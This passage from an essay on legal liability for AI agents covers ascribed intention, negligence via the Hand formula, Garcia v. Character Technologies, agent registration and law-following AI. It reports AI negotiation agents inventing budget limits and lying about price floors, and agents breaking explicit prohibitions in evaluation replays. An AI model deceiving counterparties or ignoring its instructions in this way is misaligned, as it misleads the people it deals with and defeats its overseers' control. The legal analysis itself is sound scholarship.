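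This ascribed intention is broader than functional intention. A court could presume that the agent intended the missed care because it was foreseeable, even if it was never the agent's aim. The presumption is a fiction, but it means no one has to argue about what the software actually intended.

Ayres and Balkin describe three ways a person or company can be liable for a program's conduct. Those who have a program act on their behalf can be liable for what it does, much as employers are liable for their employees. People can be liable for training, designing or supervising a program badly. And a company that hosts a program for others to use can be liable if it fails to make the program reasonably safe.

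They also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without this rule, people might keep quiet about the powerful for fear of making an honest mistake, but a chatbot has no such fear. Ayres and Balkin compare a chatbot that produces a list of crimes somebody never committed to a defective product rather than a careless journalist. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs and testing.

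Fear of liability might lead a company to make its chatbot refuse to discuss even a politician's real convictions. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect malicious human speakers just because somebody wants to listen to them. This doesn't fully answer the practical worry, but the problem is smaller under a reasonable-care standard than under strict liability, because a company that took good precautions wouldn't be liable for every false sentence.

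### The clinic in court

Suppose the managers wanted full diaries, the supplier sold software to fill them, and nobody realised that the agent ignored urgency. One of the patients sues. The table compares two rules, one that applies only to people who intentionally or knowingly delayed urgent care and one that requires reasonable care.

| | Did they intend or know about the delay? | Did they take reasonable care? |
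|---|---|---|
| Supplier | No | No, if ordinary testing would have revealed the problem |
| Managers | No | No, if they ran the agent for months without auditing its log |
| Receptionist | No | Probably, if she had no time or authority to check the list |

The patient loses against all three under the intent rule, but may win against the supplier, the managers' clinic or both under the reasonable-care rule. Neither rule requires the court to decide what the agent understood.

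It still has to decide how much care is reasonable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. On this test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. For harms that can happen several times a year, we can replace P with the number of cases the precaution would prevent.

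Suppose a daily check of the list costs $30, or $7,500 over 250 working days, and prevents two missed urgent cases a year, each with an average loss of $50,000. The clinic is negligent if it skips the check, because spending $7,500 would prevent $100,000 of harm. Putting a price on a missed urgent case is a moral decision, just as choosing w was earlier.

If the supplier improves the agent so much that the check would prevent only one missed case in 50 years, the expected saving is $1,000 a year, and the clinic can reasonably skip the check. But under a reasonable-care rule, the one patient who misses care in those 50 years gets nothing. Under strict liability, the clinic would have to pay that patient even though it did nothing wrong. A reasonable-care rule therefore closes most of the gap that an intent rule leaves, and the remaining victims can be compensated under strict liability without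 a false finding that somebody was careless.

### Treating machine conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law should sometimes treat what an AI system does as intentional, without treating the system as a person. They divide the legal questions into three layers: status (whether something is a legal person with rights), attribution (whose intention or responsibility the law should recognise), and governance (arrangements such as regulation and insurance).

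Courts already attribute intentions without looking into a mind. They convict companies of crimes by attributing employees' knowledge and intentions to the company. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man argued that he had been joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm. He lost because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

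- how much it does on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is.

The same conduct could count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

They tested the second factor by asking an AI agent to build a server and then sabotaging its work with missing software, locked files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. They also ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, in which AI agents invented budget ceilings that weren't in their instructions. An AI coding agent designed and ran both experiments with little human steering, which is a good reason for others to repeat them.

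Suppose a supplier's AI agent, negotiating with a clinic, falsely says the supplier can't accept less than $40,000. If fraud requires a deliberate lie, the supplier could argue that no human told one. Attributing the false statement to the supplier, as if a salesperson had made it, would remove that excuse.

But the factor about explanation seems out of place. If a company can't explain what its system did, a court may have reason to demand less proof from the victim, but this isn't evidence that the system did anything on purpose. Gervais and Nay also overstate their disagreement with Ayres and Balkin, whom they cite as denying that machines can have intentions. Ayres and Balkin would let courts ascribe intentions to programs too, and both proposals make humans and companies answer for the results.

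Criminal law is harder to apply because punishment expresses moral blame. Gervais and Nay would mostly keep it in reserve and focus on the decision to deploy a system. People act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. As evidence about AI agents accumulates, companies find it harder to deny that they knew the risk, and deliberately avoiding tests can count as knowledge. The clinic's supplier could therefore be blameless at first, then negligent, then reckless, while supplying the same software.

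### Suing the maker

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after forming an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. According to the complaint, the chatbot failed to direct him to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. As Gervais and Nay describe the case, the company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' creative expression and that its output was protected speech. At an early stage, the court refused to dismiss the case on that basis and treated the chatbot's design as a possible source of liability, without requiring proof that the chatbot wished the boy harm.

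Suppose a state sued a company for advertising its chatbot as safe for children when the chatbot had encouraged some of them to stop eating. The word "encouraged" could also describe a dangerous friend, but the state would be suing the company over what its people told the public. It could condemn the chatbot's conduct without arguing that the chatbot should answer for it.

### When there is nobody to sue

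Lawsuits like *Garcia* are possible when the chatbot's maker is known. In a 2026 paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan sorts AI agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She tests each category against agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five fail in the third category because there is no responsible person for the law to reach.

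Some legal scholars have proposed making AI agents legal persons, so that victims could sue the agents themselves. Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years the law has recognised nonhuman persons, including companies, Hindu idols and Islamic charitable endowments, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. A victim would gain nothing by suing an AI agent that had legal personhood but no representative and no money.

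Her alternative draws on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and driverless cars. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and a way to suspend it. Together they should let investigators trace an agent to someone who can pay for the harm and stop the agent. Criminals won't register their agents, so registration would work only if banks, websites and other services refused to deal with unregistered ones, much as an airport can refuse an unregistered plane.

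### Agents that obey the law

Lawsuits come only after the harm. To prevent harm, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings. They are especially worried about governments, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. Someone who wants to abuse power may need the cooperation of many human employees, some of whom will refuse, whereas "AI henchmen", their term for agents that are loyal but not law-abiding, might all comply.

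They would impose legal duties directly on AI agents. An agent would be a "legal actor", something that can act and owe duties but need not have rights. They point out that young children have legal rights while owing fewer duties than adults, and argue that duties can exist without rights too. They acknowledge the ugly precedent of slavery, in which the law imposed duties on enslaved people while denying them rights. This precedent would matter much more if AI systems turned out to be moral patients.

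One could object that an AI agent is only a tool. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that we should blame a murderer, not the knife. But if a knife could detect that somebody was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Many crimes also require a guilty mind. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring an agent's knowledge and intentions from the information it received, its instructions, its written reasoning, or studies of its internal workings. Lawmakers could instead define new offences that don't require a guilty mind. For example, an agent might commit "deceptive business practice*" (the asterisk distinguishes it from the human crime) by making a false statement that a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected to cause harm.

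A legal actor somewhat resembles Semler's deontic moral agent, because both can violate a requirement without necessarily deserving blame. But Semler's agent needs moral concepts, while a legal actor only needs the ability to work out what the law requires and comply. Imposing a legal duty on the clinic's agent therefore wouldn't imply that it could do moral wrong.

Humans remain responsible under the proposal, and O'Keefe and colleagues want developers and users to have a duty to ensure their agents follow the law. That duty is necessary because even explicit prohibitions can fail, as a few of UK AISI's replays with Claude Mythos 5 showed. An agent could also obey every law and still put people who depend on buses at the back of the queue.

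### Machine agency as an excuse

The opposite danger is that talking about what machines do will protect the people who use them from blame. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* describes an "ethics sink" as a responsibility gap that people hide by mistakenly treating something as a moral agent. The clinic's managers would create one if they told the two patients that the agent had made a mistake and been retrained, and then considered the matter closed.

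To prevent this, the paper proposes that public offices trace every decision involving AI back to people who have real discretion and who would mind being punished. A receptionist in a moral crumple zone would mind being punished but has no real discretion. Officials must also be able to check whether a system works correctly, which doesn't always require understanding how it works internally. For example, if software highlights where two documents disagree, an official can check the result by reading both.

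The paper is too optimistic in concluding that such checks are always feasible in a bureaucracy whose documents and decisions people can read. An official cannot check 10,000 pairs of documents a day. Checking a sample will reveal common errors but may miss a rare one that causes somebody to lose their home.

People may still blame the wrong party even when everyone agrees that the machine can't be at fault. Some of Nguyen's mock jurors, after being told that the machine couldn't be at fault, blamed the victim or the user instead of the company.

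*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) distinguishes two views of agency. On the mechanistic view, an agent represents the world, has goals and acts to achieve them. On the volitional view, an agent also has purposes of its own and chooses partly in light of the kind of person it wants to become. Dai thinks AI systems may be agents in the first sense but not the second, because their purposes come from other people. In an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, a computer is calculating the payroll only because somebody uses it for that.

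Dai argues that AI systems can't be held responsible even on the mechanistic view. One reason is that a language model can output the sentence "action A is better than action B" without controlling which action happens. This argument was stronger in April 2024 than it is now, since the clinic's agent moves the appointments itself. Dai also argues that blaming a model for single pieces of text would miss broader patterns of harm, and that there may be no penalty to impose on it. Both points still seem right.

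Dai therefore proposes to judge AI as the outcome of political processes where people with conflicting goals decide what to build and how to use it. In some asylum cases, for instance, translation apps replaced human translators and made consequential mistakes. Dai would ask who made the decisions that led to this, and how the people affected could have had more power over those decisions. For the clinic, this means asking who decided that full diaries mattered so much, and whether anyone consulted the patients who depend on buses. Those patients could object to being ignored even if the agent had never harmed them.

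A fair process can still produce a bad queue. Dai draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that a democratic procedure is legitimate partly because it tends to produce correct decisions. Even if the clinic consulted patients about the queue, it would still have to check whether the urgent ones see a doctor.
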